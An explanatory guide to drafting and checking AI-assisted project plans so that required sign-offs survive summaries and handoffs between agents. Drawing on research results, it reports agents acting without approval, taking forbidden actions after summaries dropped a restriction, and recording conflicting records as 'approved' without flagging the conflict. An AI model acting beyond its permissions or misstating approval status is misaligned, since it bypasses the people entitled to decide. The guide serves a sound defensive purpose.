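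The documents a workplace assistant can read depend on the product and how the firm has set it up. Anghel and Cioara describe Microsoft 365 Copilot as able to answer questions and retrieve information across several Microsoft tools. They describe Atlassian's AI features mainly as help with drafting and summarising inside products such as Jira and Confluence, and Asana's as help with project summaries, milestones and tasks at risk. These features change often, so the employee should check the maker's current documentation. The employee can also quickly test the assistant by asking it to quote the row of the approval table that covers $60,000 and give the document's date. If it can't, the employee should paste the table into the request.

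A formal process model describes the activities in a process, their order, who is responsible for them and where the process branches. Many firms draw these models in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard set of symbols. In a purchasing model, a decision point might send commitments above $50,000 to the finance director and smaller ones to the department head.

*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) proposes two uses for a BPMN model. An agent can read it to learn how the firm works, and software can run it as a workflow. In a workflow, an agent might analyse a purchase request, but the model would determine the next step, and the workflow could pause for a person's approval. The paper argues for this design but doesn't show that it produces better plans, and most of the team work for Semtation, whose SemTalk software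 creates such models. Building a model for one rollout would be too much work, but if the firm already has one for purchasing, the employee should give it to the assistant.

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes a test that a firm could copy to compare some of these methods. An agent receives ten purchase requests and must decide whether each complies with 11 company rules, which include approval thresholds and restrictions on suppliers. The same model handles the requests without access to the rules, with document search, and with a structured store of the firm's knowledge. Ten requests are too few to show which method is best in general, but a firm could run the same test on ten of its own past purchases, for which it already knows the correct approvals.

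A published standard is a weaker substitute for the firm's own rules because it can't contain the firm's thresholds. According to a review by Anghel and Cioara, a 2025 study by Sarim and colleagues asked models to break software projects into tasks. It compared prompts that used ISO 21502, an international standard for project management guidance, with other prompting strategies, including prompts with worked examples. The review gives no result for the ISO-guided prompts, so it doesn't show whether they produced better task breakdowns.

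### Facts that the obvious document doesn't show

Search works much better when a document states the rule. For a benchmark in *Era by Eon* (September 2026), Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues generated a fictional financial technology company with 250 customers and thousands of sales records, support tickets and recorded calls. They compared questions whose rules were stated in the question or a document with questions that depended on a hidden fact.

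In one of the hidden-fact questions, the agent had to find the discount a customer was owed for poor service. The contract record showed 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson had made a promise that no document mentioned: five percentage points for each month in which the customer reported an urgent problem, up to 15%. The customer had reported urgent problems in four different months, so the right answer was 15%.

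These are the results for the four strongest models, all in the same agent program:

| Model | Correct when the rule was stated | Correct when a fact was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 of 27 (93%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 of 27 (89%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 27 (93%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 of 27 (81%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result on hidden facts, 18 of 24, in a program that could not run code. Gruenbaum and colleagues did not test that combination of model and program on the questions with stated rules.

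The hardest questions required the agent to choose between similar records. In one, a customer had received several renewal proposals, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. On this question and a similar one about two versions of an engineering roadmap, the agents were right once in 72 attempts combined. The four agents that used the two best models searched less on these questions than on any others, and never declined to answer. They may have found a plausible record and stopped looking.

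A shared drive with three versions of the approval table could cause the same mistake, though a clear label might prevent it. In another question, two sales systems listed different amounts for a deal, but one record showed which system the company relied on. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in only one of six. The employee should give the assistant only the current table, marked with its date and the words "replaces all earlier versions".

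The benchmark also offers some support for including records of finished projects. One question required agents to work out an unstated method from an old sales report and apply it to current data. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 12 of their attempts, while the other four models failed in all 24 of theirs. A strong model might also infer from records of past purchases that legal review comes before final budget approval, but the employee should still confirm it.

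The figures come from one generated company and eight hidden-fact questions, so most of the differences between agents could be due to chance. The two sets of questions also differ in more than whether the rule is stated. Gruenbaum and colleagues work for Eon, which developed the benchmark, and they have not measured how well a person would do. The test was easier than office work in one respect, because the company's data always contained evidence of the hidden fact. In a real office, the finance director may never have told anyone in writing about the last week of the quarter, and an assistant could not find that out by searching.

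Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written store of the facts that employees learn in their first weeks, but they have not yet tested how much it would help. The list of numbered rules is a small version of such a store.

### Rules that the assistant reads but doesn't follow

An assistant can have the right rule and still not apply it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated support desk. After an outage, company policy required the agent to offer a customer an extension first, then a 50% service credit if the customer declined. The agent could pay a refund only if the customer declined both. In the test, the customer declined the extension and asked for a refund.

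Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tried this five times each in three set-ups:

| Set-up | Retrieved the policy | Recorded the required credit offer |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| A coordinator that passes work to specialist agents | 30 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| One agent that loads its tools by role | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Every agent had the policy, but at least a third of the attempts in each set-up lacked the required step. Stettler and colleagues work for Skilder, which makes the role-based system in the last row. Their commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result, because Skilder's system did no better than the simplest set-up.

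A later test used a software rule that blocked a refund until the agent had recorded the earlier steps. Without the block, agents paid refunds too early in 9 of 30 attempts with all the tools and in 5 of 30 with the role-based system. With it, they paid none too early in either set-up.

A text plan has no such block. An assistant could quote rule 2 correctly in the plan's introduction and still schedule the contract signature before the security decision. The rule number therefore belongs on the same line as the sign-off and its dates, where a reader can see a conflict, rather than in a list of policies at the end.

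### Assuming, asking or flagging

Employees often ask for a plan without supplying any rules. The assistant could then assume the generic steps, ask before drafting, or write the draft and flag what it doesn't know. For contract review at the invented firm, the three responses might look like this:

- Assume: "Legal team reviews the contract, days 6–15."
- Ask: "Who reviews supplier contracts at your firm, and how long does it usually take?"
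- Flag: "Contract review: no rule found. Ask the legal team who reviews the contract and how long it takes. All later dates are provisional."

If the assistant assumes the generic steps, the employee gets a usable draft immediately, even if they are new and couldn't answer a question about approvals. Most firms of 500 people have some form of contract review, and deleting an unnecessary line is easier than noticing a missing one. But a guess such as "days 6–15" looks like a fact about the firm.

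Asking first works well when the employee knows the answer. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete requests, estimates that answering agents' questions would raise their success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was unclear and by 8.1 points when the context was unclear. The estimate is much less encouraging for constraints, the category closest to sign-offs. Agents succeeded far less often when a constraint was missing than when it was ambiguous, and clarification left that gap almost unchanged, at 33.6 points. This may be because agents rarely ask about a rule if nothing in the request hints at it.

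An assistant that asks questions often may still misjudge when one is needed. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask for missing details. Its agent asked for details on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how accurate that judgment was. An employee who has to answer ten questions about a $300 drawing tool may stop using the assistant for plans.

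A draft that flags its assumptions gives the employee something to take to the approvers, and a finance director can correct a specific line faster than she can explain the whole process. But a flag may not lead anyone to check. *LHAW* (2026), a set of tests that removes details from long tasks, treats it as false confidence when an agent states an assumption without asking for confirmation. A busy reader might skip "all later dates are provisional" and tell the sales team that the launch is on day 30.

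For a draft plan, the best default is probably to include the generic steps, flag each one that isn't based on a rule, and put the most important questions at the top. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, has a category for this combination of proceeding and asking. For the analytics tool, the questions might be whether the firm has an approval table, whether the tool will hold customer data and whether it will connect to a live system. Each flag should name someone who can confirm the step, which partly answers the objection about false confidence.

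This default depends on the plan being easy to change until somebody acts on it. An agent that can place the order itself should ask and wait, because a wrong assumption could commit the firm to $60,000 before anyone reads the flag.

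## Checking the draft and recalculating the date

Even if the assistant had the firm's rules, somebody has to check its plan before other people rely on the date. Reading from top to bottom for gaps works badly because nothing in the draft marks a missing sign-off. It is easier to start from the commitments, since almost any draft mentions buying something or connecting it to something, even if it mentions no approvals.

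### From commitments to sign-offs

The check has six steps:

1. Mark every line where the firm would spend money, sign or accept terms, share data, or change a live system.
2. Attach the sign-off that each commitment triggers under the firm's rules.
3. Name the approver and what they need before they can start.
4. Write down the lead time and where the figure came from.
5. Mark the first task that must wait for the decision.
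6. Recalculate the dates.

In the original 30-day draft, "choose a tool" commits money, although the line gives no price. "Connect it and load the data" makes two commitments, one involving a live system and the other customer data, and they have different approvers. No line mentions a signature, but a supplier is unlikely to provide a $60,000 tool without one, so the reviewer has to add it. If a line is unclear, it helps to ask what the firm couldn't undo afterwards. For example, the team can delete invented test records but can't take back customer records the supplier has already received.

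For the invented firm, the first five steps might produce this list:

| Sign-off | Commitment | Approver | What the request needs | Lead time (working days) | What must wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget approval | Money | Finance director | Quote and business case | 10 | Signature |
| Security assessment | Data and live system | Head of security | Intake form and the supplier's evidence | 15 | Signature |
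| Privacy assessment | Data | Operations director | Description of the data use, and the security findings | 10 | Loading real customer data |
| Contract review | Signature | Legal team | The supplier's terms | 15 | Signature |
| Purchase order | Money | Finance director | Signed contract and purchase request | 5 | The supplier's work, including setup |
| Change approval | Live system | Change-advisory board | Test results and rollback plan | 5.5 | Live connection |

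The lead times are illustrative, except for the 5.5 days, which is the average wait under the board's weekly calendar. Fifteen days for contract review is optimistic, since Ironclad's average for a software licence is about 25 working days from creation to signature.

The team also can't submit a request until it has the information the reviewer needs. The head of security can't assess a supplier before the team has chosen one, and the board can't read test results before the team has tested anything. If the team submitted all six requests on day 1, reviewers would return most of them as incomplete.

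### The recalculated schedule

With those lead times, the plan looks like this:

| Step | Length in working days | Days | Starts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 5 | 1–5 | The project begins |
| Budget approval | 10 | 6–15 | Selection |
| Security assessment | 15 | 16–30 | Budget approval |
| Privacy assessment | 10 | 16–25 | Budget approval |
| Contract review | 15 | 16–30 | Budget approval |
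| Purchase order | 5 | 31–35 | Signature on day 30 |
| Setup, on a copy of the order system | 10 | 36–45 | Purchase order |
| Testing, with invented records | 5 | 46–50 | Setup |
| Change approval | 5.5 | 51 to midday on 56 | Testing |
| Training | 5 | 51–55 | Testing |
| Launch, with the live connection and real data | 5 | Midday on 56 to midday on 61 | Change approval and training |

Steps that run at the same time count only once, at the length of the longest. The three reviews therefore add 15 days, and the training fits inside the wait for the board:

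5 + 10 + 15 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 5.5 + 5 = 60.5 working days

The draft allowed 30 days, but the recalculated plan takes 60.5. Done one after another, the steps would take 90.5 days. Running the reviews at the same time saves 25 days, and training users during the wait for change approval saves another five. Waiting for decisions takes up 35.5 of the 60.5 days. The team's own tasks take as long as they did in the draft, provided that the team can repeat the tested connection on the live system within the launch week.

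Project managers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, because only a change to that chain moves the end date. The privacy assessment has five days to spare, so a faster privacy specialist would not bring the launch forward. The specialist will probably need those days anyway, because the assessment depends on the security findings. The lawyer's work and the security assessment both take 15 days, so a faster lawyer would help only if the security assessment also got faster.

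The firm's rules require the privacy decision only before real customer data goes into the tool, which happens at launch. This plan also delays signing until that decision is made, because if the operations director refused on day 40, the firm would already be paying for a tool it couldn't use as planned.

Once the employee knows the start date, the plan should use the board's actual calendar instead of the 5.5-day average. If the project starts on a Monday, testing ends on a Friday and the request can reach the board before its 10 a.m. cut-off the following Monday. The board decides on Thursday, training ends on Friday, and the launch runs from day 56 to day 60. If the project starts on a Tuesday, testing ends on a Monday evening, after that day's cut-off. The board then decides on day 58, and a launch that begins the next morning ends on day 63. Starting one day later therefore delays the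 finish by four working days. Neither finish date allows for a change freeze.

### Why the assistant should not supply the lead times

An employee who doesn't know how long the legal team takes may ask the assistant. No known study has tested how well models estimate approval lead times. Researchers have tested models' estimates of how long their own work will take, and found large errors, with some estimates too high and others too low.

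In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 short tasks and asked each model how many seconds it would need. The headline result, that models overestimate their running time by four to seven times, applies only to the larger models. The median estimate was 6.1 times the real time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, while two small open models guessed too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times.

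Newer models do better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, compared forecasts with real running times on 222 tasks, including coding, computer use and research:

| Model | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | About 3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 times |
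| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 times |

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The averages also leave out much of the error, because high and low forecasts partly cancel out. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of 2.9.

The pattern was different for budgets in *BAGEN*, where Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped five models at points during a task and asked how much more of a budget they would need to finish. Most of the budgets were in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, but one simulated warehouse had limits on money, weeks and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and task environment, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On attempts that eventually failed, they still predicted success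 more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

An employee therefore can't correct an assistant's figure by dividing it by four or adding a third. These studies also didn't measure waiting time. A contract may take 22 days because the lawyer is busy with an acquisition, which the project description wouldn't mention. Garikaparthi points out that models have no basis for estimating outside delays, including how long a user takes to respond.

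*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a more promising way to ask for an estimate. It had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate how long tasks would take a human expert, with tasks of known difficulty in the prompt as reference points. The employee could give the assistant the times the legal team took for its last three sign-offs, though the estimate would then be based mostly on the firm's records.

### Allowing for returns and delays

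The 60.5 days assume that nobody sends a request back. Suppose that the security assessment and the contract review each have a 30% chance of one return that costs five days. Suppose also that the two are independent, so a return in one doesn't make a return in the other any more likely. The chance that neither comes back is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which leaves a 51% chance of at least one return. Because the reviews run side by side, two returns delay the signature no more than one does:

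expected addition = 0.51 × 5 = 2.55 working days

The average total is then about 63 days, but the project would take either 60.5 days, if both reviews went smoothly, or 65.5, if at least one did not. Each review will probably go smoothly, yet the project is slightly more likely to be late than on time. If the sales team wants a date to give customers, day 66 is safer than day 61.

The more sign-offs a plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will be late. If six independent sign-offs each have an 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all six do is only 26% (0.8⁶). To raise that to 80%, each would need about a 96% chance. A late sign-off doesn't always delay the launch, though, because the schedule has spare days after some of them.

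The assumption that delays are independent is doubtful, since the same problem often delays several sign-offs in one project. If the employee describes the customer data vaguely, the security, privacy and legal reviewers may all send the request back. The finance director approves both the budget and the purchase request, so one long absence could delay both. A late security finding can also reopen a contract that the lawyers thought they had finished.

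When sign-offs are late for shared reasons, the delays are concentrated in fewer projects. In the extreme case, where all six sign-offs are on time together or late together, all six arrive on time in 80% of projects instead of 26%. For the two parallel reviews, the expected delay falls from 2.55 days to 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 days. But the projects that are delayed then have several late sign-offs, and delays to consecutive steps add up. If a budget approval and the purchase order that follows it are each five days late, the launch moves back ten days. A firm with records of ten or more similar projects can avoid assuming that delays are independent by counting how many of those projects got every decision on time.

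### Ways to shorten the plan

The employee now has a plan that takes twice as long as the one they asked for. The table shows how four changes would affect the 60.5 days, each on its own:

| Change | Assumption | New total | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the budget request on day 1 | The finance director accepts an estimate | 55.5 | The final quote may need a second approval |
| Start the reviews while the budget request waits | The firm's rules allow this order | 50.5 | Reviewers waste their time if the finance director refuses |
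| Use a supplier the firm has already approved | Security and contract review take 5 days each, and privacy still takes 10 | 55.5 | The approved supplier's tool may be a worse fit |
| Begin with a smaller phase that uses only monthly sales totals | No customer data and no live connection | 60, or 55 if setup takes 5 days | The other features need their own sign-offs later |

The smaller first phase saves little time. It removes the wait for the board and most of the security and privacy work, but contract review still takes 15 days, and there is no longer a wait during which the training can take place. The smaller phase may still be worth doing because fewer sign-offs can go wrong. But the employee should not use it to get under an approval limit. Many firms forbid splitting a purchase for that purpose, and an approver who learns that the team always meant to buy the whole tool may apply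 the limit to the full price.

The savings also overlap. Once the reviews run alongside the budget request, submitting that request on day 1 saves no more time, because the 15-day reviews finish last either way. With all four changes, the plan would take 35 days if the privacy screening needed no more than five days. That is still five days past the requested date, and the project would be smaller than the employee wanted.

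Some preparation takes almost no effort. The team can ask the supplier for its security report and registration forms during selection, and write the rollback plan during setup. These tasks make reviewers less likely to send the request back, even if they don't shorten the planned schedule.

### Sign-offs the firm does not have

A reviewer who has found six missing sign-offs may add unnecessary ones to be safe. If the employee added the board of directors' approval from the invented two-prompt test to the plan, with a ten-day wait for the signature, the total would rise to 70.5 days. The team would be waiting for a decision that nobody expects to make. Colleagues who notice one unnecessary approval may also doubt the required ones.

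Each sign-off in the plan should therefore be backed by a rule or by a person who has confirmed that they need to decide. If there is no rule, the employee should ask whether the sign-off is needed and keep the line until somebody answers. If the answer is no, the employee can mark the approval as "not required" and name the person who confirmed it. This check filters out unneeded sign-offs without dropping required ones.

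### A second model as reviewer

The employee could ask another model to check the plan, but "Is anything missing?" is probably the wrong question. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models as reviewers of clinical notes, which AI tools now draft from doctors' consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one with a single error. In some pairs the error was a missing fact, and in others it was an added or altered one. The models scored each note against a transcript of the consultation.

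Across eight setups, the reviewer gave the faulty note the lower score 79–94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic rewriting of the instructions did not make the models useful at finding omissions in a single note. A model from another company had the same weakness.

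Results improved when the reviewer first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Another flagged 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both still missed most omissions, and both failed when the fact missing from one section appeared in another. A reviewer could miss a gap in a plan in the same way if the summary mentioned "full legal approval" but the schedule had no contract review.

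Checking a plan may be easier because the employee already has the list, and it contains six sign-offs instead of dozens of medical facts. Nobody is known to have tested this. A request to the second model could read:

> For each numbered rule, quote the one line of the schedule that meets it, with the approver, the decision date and the task that depends on the approval. If no single line meets the rule, write "missing". Then list every approval in the plan that no rule requires.

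If the employee only wants to know what was removed from the previous version of a plan, ordinary document comparison is more reliable than a model. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a shortened copy and asked what was missing. The models did poorly, although simple methods could solve the task.

A second model may be better at judging a request that someone has already given it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EntCollabBench, a simulated company in which agents act as finance, legal and procurement approvers. The researchers extracted 290 rules from GitLab's handbook and the GDPR. For each case, the agent reads a request form and the supporting documents, then has to approve the request, reject it, or ask for missing documents or an earlier approval. It must also cite the rule behind its decision.

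| Model | Single approvals (80 tasks) | Multi-step approvals (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 35% |

A task counts as correct only if every approver gets it right, so the scores for individual roles are often higher than the task scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 88% of individual finance decisions right, 89% of legal ones and 77% of procurement ones. Procurement was DeepSeek-V4-Flash's best role, at 89%, so no role was hardest for every model.

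The cases include rules that almost apply, which is useful practice for catching sign-offs that a project doesn't need. In one case, a worker returned to the company for a new contract. A rule on extending contracts covered "staff augmentation" workers, but this person was listed on the form as a "contingent" worker, so the agent had to leave that rule out.

On average, the models got 61% of three-stage cases right after the first stage, 30% after the second and 22% after the third. With only 20 multi-step tasks, each one changes a model's score by five percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The drop is still a reason to have the second model check one sign-off at a time, rather than the whole chain in a single request.

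The benchmark does not show whether a model would notice that a plan is missing a sign-off, because each request names the approvers and the documents they should read. It also covers only models older than GPT-6 Astra. In a real firm, a model's "approve" is not a sign-off, because the delegation of authority gives the decision on a $60,000 tool to the finance director.

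## Keeping approvals binding when the plan is passed on

The invented firm's recalculated plan has all six sign-offs in the right order. Over the next 60 working days, people will ask assistants to summarise it for meetings, turn it into task lists and pass parts of it to agents. Any of these versions could omit a sign-off, or mention it without requiring anyone to wait for it.

### How "must not start" becomes "in progress"

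Suppose a plan contains the line "Setup must not start until legal signs off the contract." On day 20, an assistant condenses the plan for a weekly update: "Legal review is due to finish on day 30, and setup starts on day 36." Another assistant then turns the update into a task list for an agent: "Start setup on day 36. Legal review is in progress."

Both shorter versions were accurate when the assistants wrote them. But under the original line, work can't start on day 36 if the lawyers are still negotiating. The task list gives the start date without that condition, so an agent that reads only the task list has no reason to wait.

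In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of loss on invented office tasks that lacked a required approval. A model with the full record first identified the missing approval. A model then rewrote that finding as a summary, plan or note, and a model chose an action from the rewritten version without seeing the full policy or the approval record. One task required a security review before anyone sent a supplier summary outside the company. The note called the approval a "formality", and the last model acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the supplier summary anyway.

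The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six model configurations. Every run began with a correct finding and nobody granted an approval along the way, so any loss happened in the rewriting. These are some of the results:

| How the finding reached the last model | Notes in which the approval no longer blocked the action | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copy of the restriction | 0% | 0% |
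| Summary in a format meant to keep its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| A similar past case in place of current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Added to an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Unresolved approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several summaries in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The last model often took a permitted action even when the note was damaged, so a firm that checks only its agents' actions would miss much of the damage.

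The rates of forbidden action depend on the set-up and vary widely between models. Sun and colleagues told the last model to trust the note and not to stop for mere caveats, so a more cautious agent might take fewer forbidden actions. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini took none, while one configuration of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took them in 58.3% of runs.

### Which words restore the block

Sun and colleagues describe a block as having four parts: the order to stop, the missing approval, the person or group who can grant it, and what to do in the meantime. They restored these parts to damaged notes, with 64 runs for each version:

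| Part restored | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| The missing approval | 73.4% |
| Who can grant it | 21.9% |
| What to do in the meantime | 10.9% |
| The order to stop | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Naming the missing approval barely helped, and "legal review is in progress" does little more than name it. The order to stop was enough to prevent the forbidden action, but a team told only to stop still has to find out why and whom to ask.

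In another test, an instruction to check for authorisation before acting cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6% without any change to the notes. This protects only the action being checked, because the next person or agent to read the notes still gets the damaged version.

### One agent or several

Firms often divide work among agents so that each has fewer tools and a narrower job. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested how this affects compliance with policy. Their agents carried out a bank's checks on new customers, in 100 variations of five cases. The same models worked in three arrangements: one agent alone, a line of three agents, and a coordinator that gave assignments to specialist agents. In the two arrangements with several agents, each agent saw only what the others wrote to it.

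The main results concern facts that had to pass through two handoffs to reach the agent that needed them. These are the shares of discovered facts that the handoffs lost:

| Model | One agent | Line of three agents | Coordinator and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The zeros for one agent follow from the design, since an agent working alone has no handoff at which to lose a fact. The coordinator arrangement was better at finding relevant facts with Qwen2.5-32B, but most of those facts never reached the agent that made the decision.

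Losing a fact in a handoff can also lead an agent to seek approval it doesn't need. In one case, a customer's name matched an entry on a watch list, but their date of birth and nationality did not. The handoff left out the mismatch, so the last agent escalated a case it should have cleared. At the invented firm, an agent that never received the note "purchase order: not required, under $5,000" could similarly request an unnecessary purchase order for a small purchase.

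The counts are small and neither model is recent. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main comparison completed the task with correct escalation and no critical violation, so working alone did not make an agent compliant. The large gap between the two models suggests that better models lose less, although Li and Wang did not test the strongest ones.

### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Even an agent that works alone may have to rely on a summary. When a long task produces more text than the model can process at once, the software replaces most of the history with a summary, and the agent continues from there.

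Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke it while the full history was available, but they broke it in 30% of runs after the history was summarized. For 81 of the summarized runs, Chen had other models judge whether the summary had kept the rule. The tested models broke the rule in 40% of the runs where the summary had left it out and in none where the summary had kept it.

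Summarising increased violations of company rules the most. It raised violations of a $100 spending limit by 43 percentage points, but had no effect on violations of a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number, which models tend to follow anyway. The summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones kept more of the rules.

Where the agent received the rule also mattered. In a smaller test, summarising caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the software kept outside the summary. Violations rose by 50 points when a user had given the rule in conversation. A firm that keeps its approval rules in a reusable instruction file should therefore check that the software leaves the file intact when it shortens the conversation history.

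Summaries can also add approvals that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves. Some summaries listed a withdrawn approval as valid, and others recorded a remark by someone without authority as permission. Agents that continued from such summaries acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs. Agents given the full history did so in none of 120 runs, but in 4 of 48 runs in a later set. Chu combined the results of two experiments after seeing them, so the exact figures need confirmation.

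Conflicting records carry a similar risk. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in company workflows, two records of a deal disagreed about its status in 50 runs. The agent that merged them chose the version closer to a firm commitment in 41 of those runs and never flagged the conflict. An agent that finds "approved" in one file and "waiting for approval" in another may likewise choose "approved".

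### Why the last step looks harmless

Suppose an agent at the invented firm is about to send the purchase order. The supplier and price are correct, but the order doesn't show whether the lawyers approved the contract, so someone who checks only the order would pass it even without that approval.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 100 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair end with the same action, but the earlier steps make it a violation in one and acceptable in the other. In one pair, an agent publishes a promotional update to a product page, with the required approval in one case and without it in the other.

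Two model-based checks judged the final action. One received the full action and the company's policies. The other also received the earlier steps and the relevant records. Before judging, it had to reconstruct the state of the work, including who had approved what and where the information was going.

| Cases | Caught from the last action alone | Caught after reconstructing the state |
|---|---|---|
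| All violations | 9 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Violations that depended on an approval or permission | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

The second check also let through 94% of the acceptable cases, so it did not succeed by rejecting every case. Access to the history alone was not enough. A simpler check that read the earlier steps without working out the current state left 92% of the violations in place.

The researchers wrote the 100 core cases to make the last action look normal, so the 9% partly reflects the design and doesn't estimate how often a real firm's checks would fail. They found a similar gap, 8% against 93%, in 40 cases adapted from an online retailer's agent logs. The second check was itself a model and could be wrong, although it agreed closely with two human reviewers.

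An approval check can also rely on a record that earlier steps have simplified. According to *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), a case can then fail to reach the right approver even if every step follows the rules. If an agent records the supplier's three-year offer as "$60,000 a year", a check on that entry will send the offer to the finance director, although the $180,000 total needs the chief executive's approval. The check should use the contract itself.

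### Effects and facts that agents can't see

Company software often makes further changes after someone saves a record. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested agents in a copy of such a system, with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The employee now has more than three items, so one workflow lowers the clearance by a level. A second workflow then takes away any equipment that needs the higher level, but the agent sees only that its assignments succeeded.

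On 50 longer tasks, four models finished without breaking a constraint 2–8% of the time when they saw only the system's ordinary replies, and 14–30% of the time when they also saw a log of every change to the database. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may predict these changes better.

A purchasing system might cancel an approval when somebody changes the price. If an agent added a $6,000 set-up fee to the invented firm's approved request, it might see only that the change was saved. The agent should therefore check the approval status after any change, and again just before it acts.

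Sometimes nothing the agent reads contains the fact that determines whether an action is allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file is only for managers and human resources staff, but neither its name nor the folder shows this. Each of five models broke company policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. The instructions encouraged this by telling the models to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions.

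Adding the company's general rules to the instructions cut violations from 95.3% to 40.7%. A separate check with access to the company's records about people and documents judged 93% of the runs correctly, compared with 69% for a check that had only the visible content. Unlike the benchmark's complete records, a real firm's would have gaps. For a project plan, the finding is a reason to give the agent access to the approval record as well as the rule. An agent can't tell from "Finance director approved" whether she approved the one-year price or the three-year contract.

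### Writing a sign-off as a blocking condition

The plan can protect a sign-off by keeping everything the next reader needs in one entry. The contract review might look like this on day 28:

| Part of the entry | Contract review at the invented firm |
|---|---|
| Stop | Do not sign the contract or start setup |
| Until | The legal team approves the supplier's final terms |
| Approver | The lawyer assigned to the request, by name |
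| Status | Not approved, checked on day 28 |
| Record | Link to the request in the legal team's system |
| Meanwhile | Write the rollback plan and prepare invented test records |

Four of these parts come from Sun and colleagues' description of a block. The dated status and the link address the problems with withdrawn approvals and hidden facts. No known study has tested the full entry on a project plan.

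The status should use a few fixed terms, such as "not requested", "waiting", "approved", "refused" and "withdrawn". "In progress" is a poor choice because it leaves the decision unclear. If the approver attached conditions, the entry should list them, because a lawyer who approves the contract "once the liability limit is $180,000" has not approved the version with a $60,000 limit.

Even a dated status can be wrong by the next morning, so the plan needs a rule that the approval record overrides the status written in the plan. The rule should also require anyone who can't open the record to treat the sign-off as not approved. Whoever hands work to an agent should check that the agent can open the link to the record. An agent without access should ask the approver.

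The entry should go into every summary and task list word for word, even if the assistant shortens everything around it. Chen tested a similar method in which the software put the original rule back after each summary, and violations fell to zero. An instruction for the assistant could read:

Whoever passes on the plan should copy every blocking condition in full, without changing its status or merging it with another task. If two records disagree about an approval, the person or assistant passing on the plan should show both and ask the approver.

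If an agent can sign, order or connect things itself, the firm also needs a software block like the one that stopped early refunds in the support-desk test. The agent's account should be unable to send the purchase order until the system contains the required approvals.

The employee can test a handoff with the paired method from LatentRiskBench. They make two copies of the plan, one with the contract approved and one with the decision still pending, and ask the assistant for a task list from each. A colleague who hasn't seen the plan then reads both lists and says, for each, whether setup may start on day 36. If the colleague says yes for the pending contract, the sign-off was lost in the handoff.
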